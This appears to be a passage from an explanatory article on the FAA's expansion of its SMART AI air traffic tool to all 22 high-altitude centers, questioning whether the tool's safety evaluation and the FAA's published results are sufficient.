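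On 2 October, Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that what Beyer called "a good conversation" with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had since eased some of his worries. A week later, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards SMART would have to meet before it expanded.

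On 10 November the FAA announced it was expanding SMART to all 22 centers that manage the country's high-altitude traffic. This was 50 days after the launch, so the 90-day evaluation was not finished if it began at the launch. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that officials said they had carried out phased testing, staff training and assessments before the expansion. But AVweb reported that the announcement did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. The FAA's public account of the results is mainly a few averages.

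By those figures, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is encouraging for a new tool, but it is fewer than four flights a day. The savings are estimates, because nobody can observe how long a flight would have taken on its original route. The FAA has not said how many recommendations its staff rejected or how many reroutes made a delay worse. Even if all 180 went well, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 60 by the rule of three.

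The launch day could provide a better test. A circuit failed at an FAA facility in Philadelphia, and a construction crew had accidentally cut the backup line, so the FAA paused flights in the Northeast, including at Kennedy and LaGuardia. There is no sign that SMART contributed to the outage, but its developers could replay that day's data and publish what the tool would have recommended before and after the lines failed.
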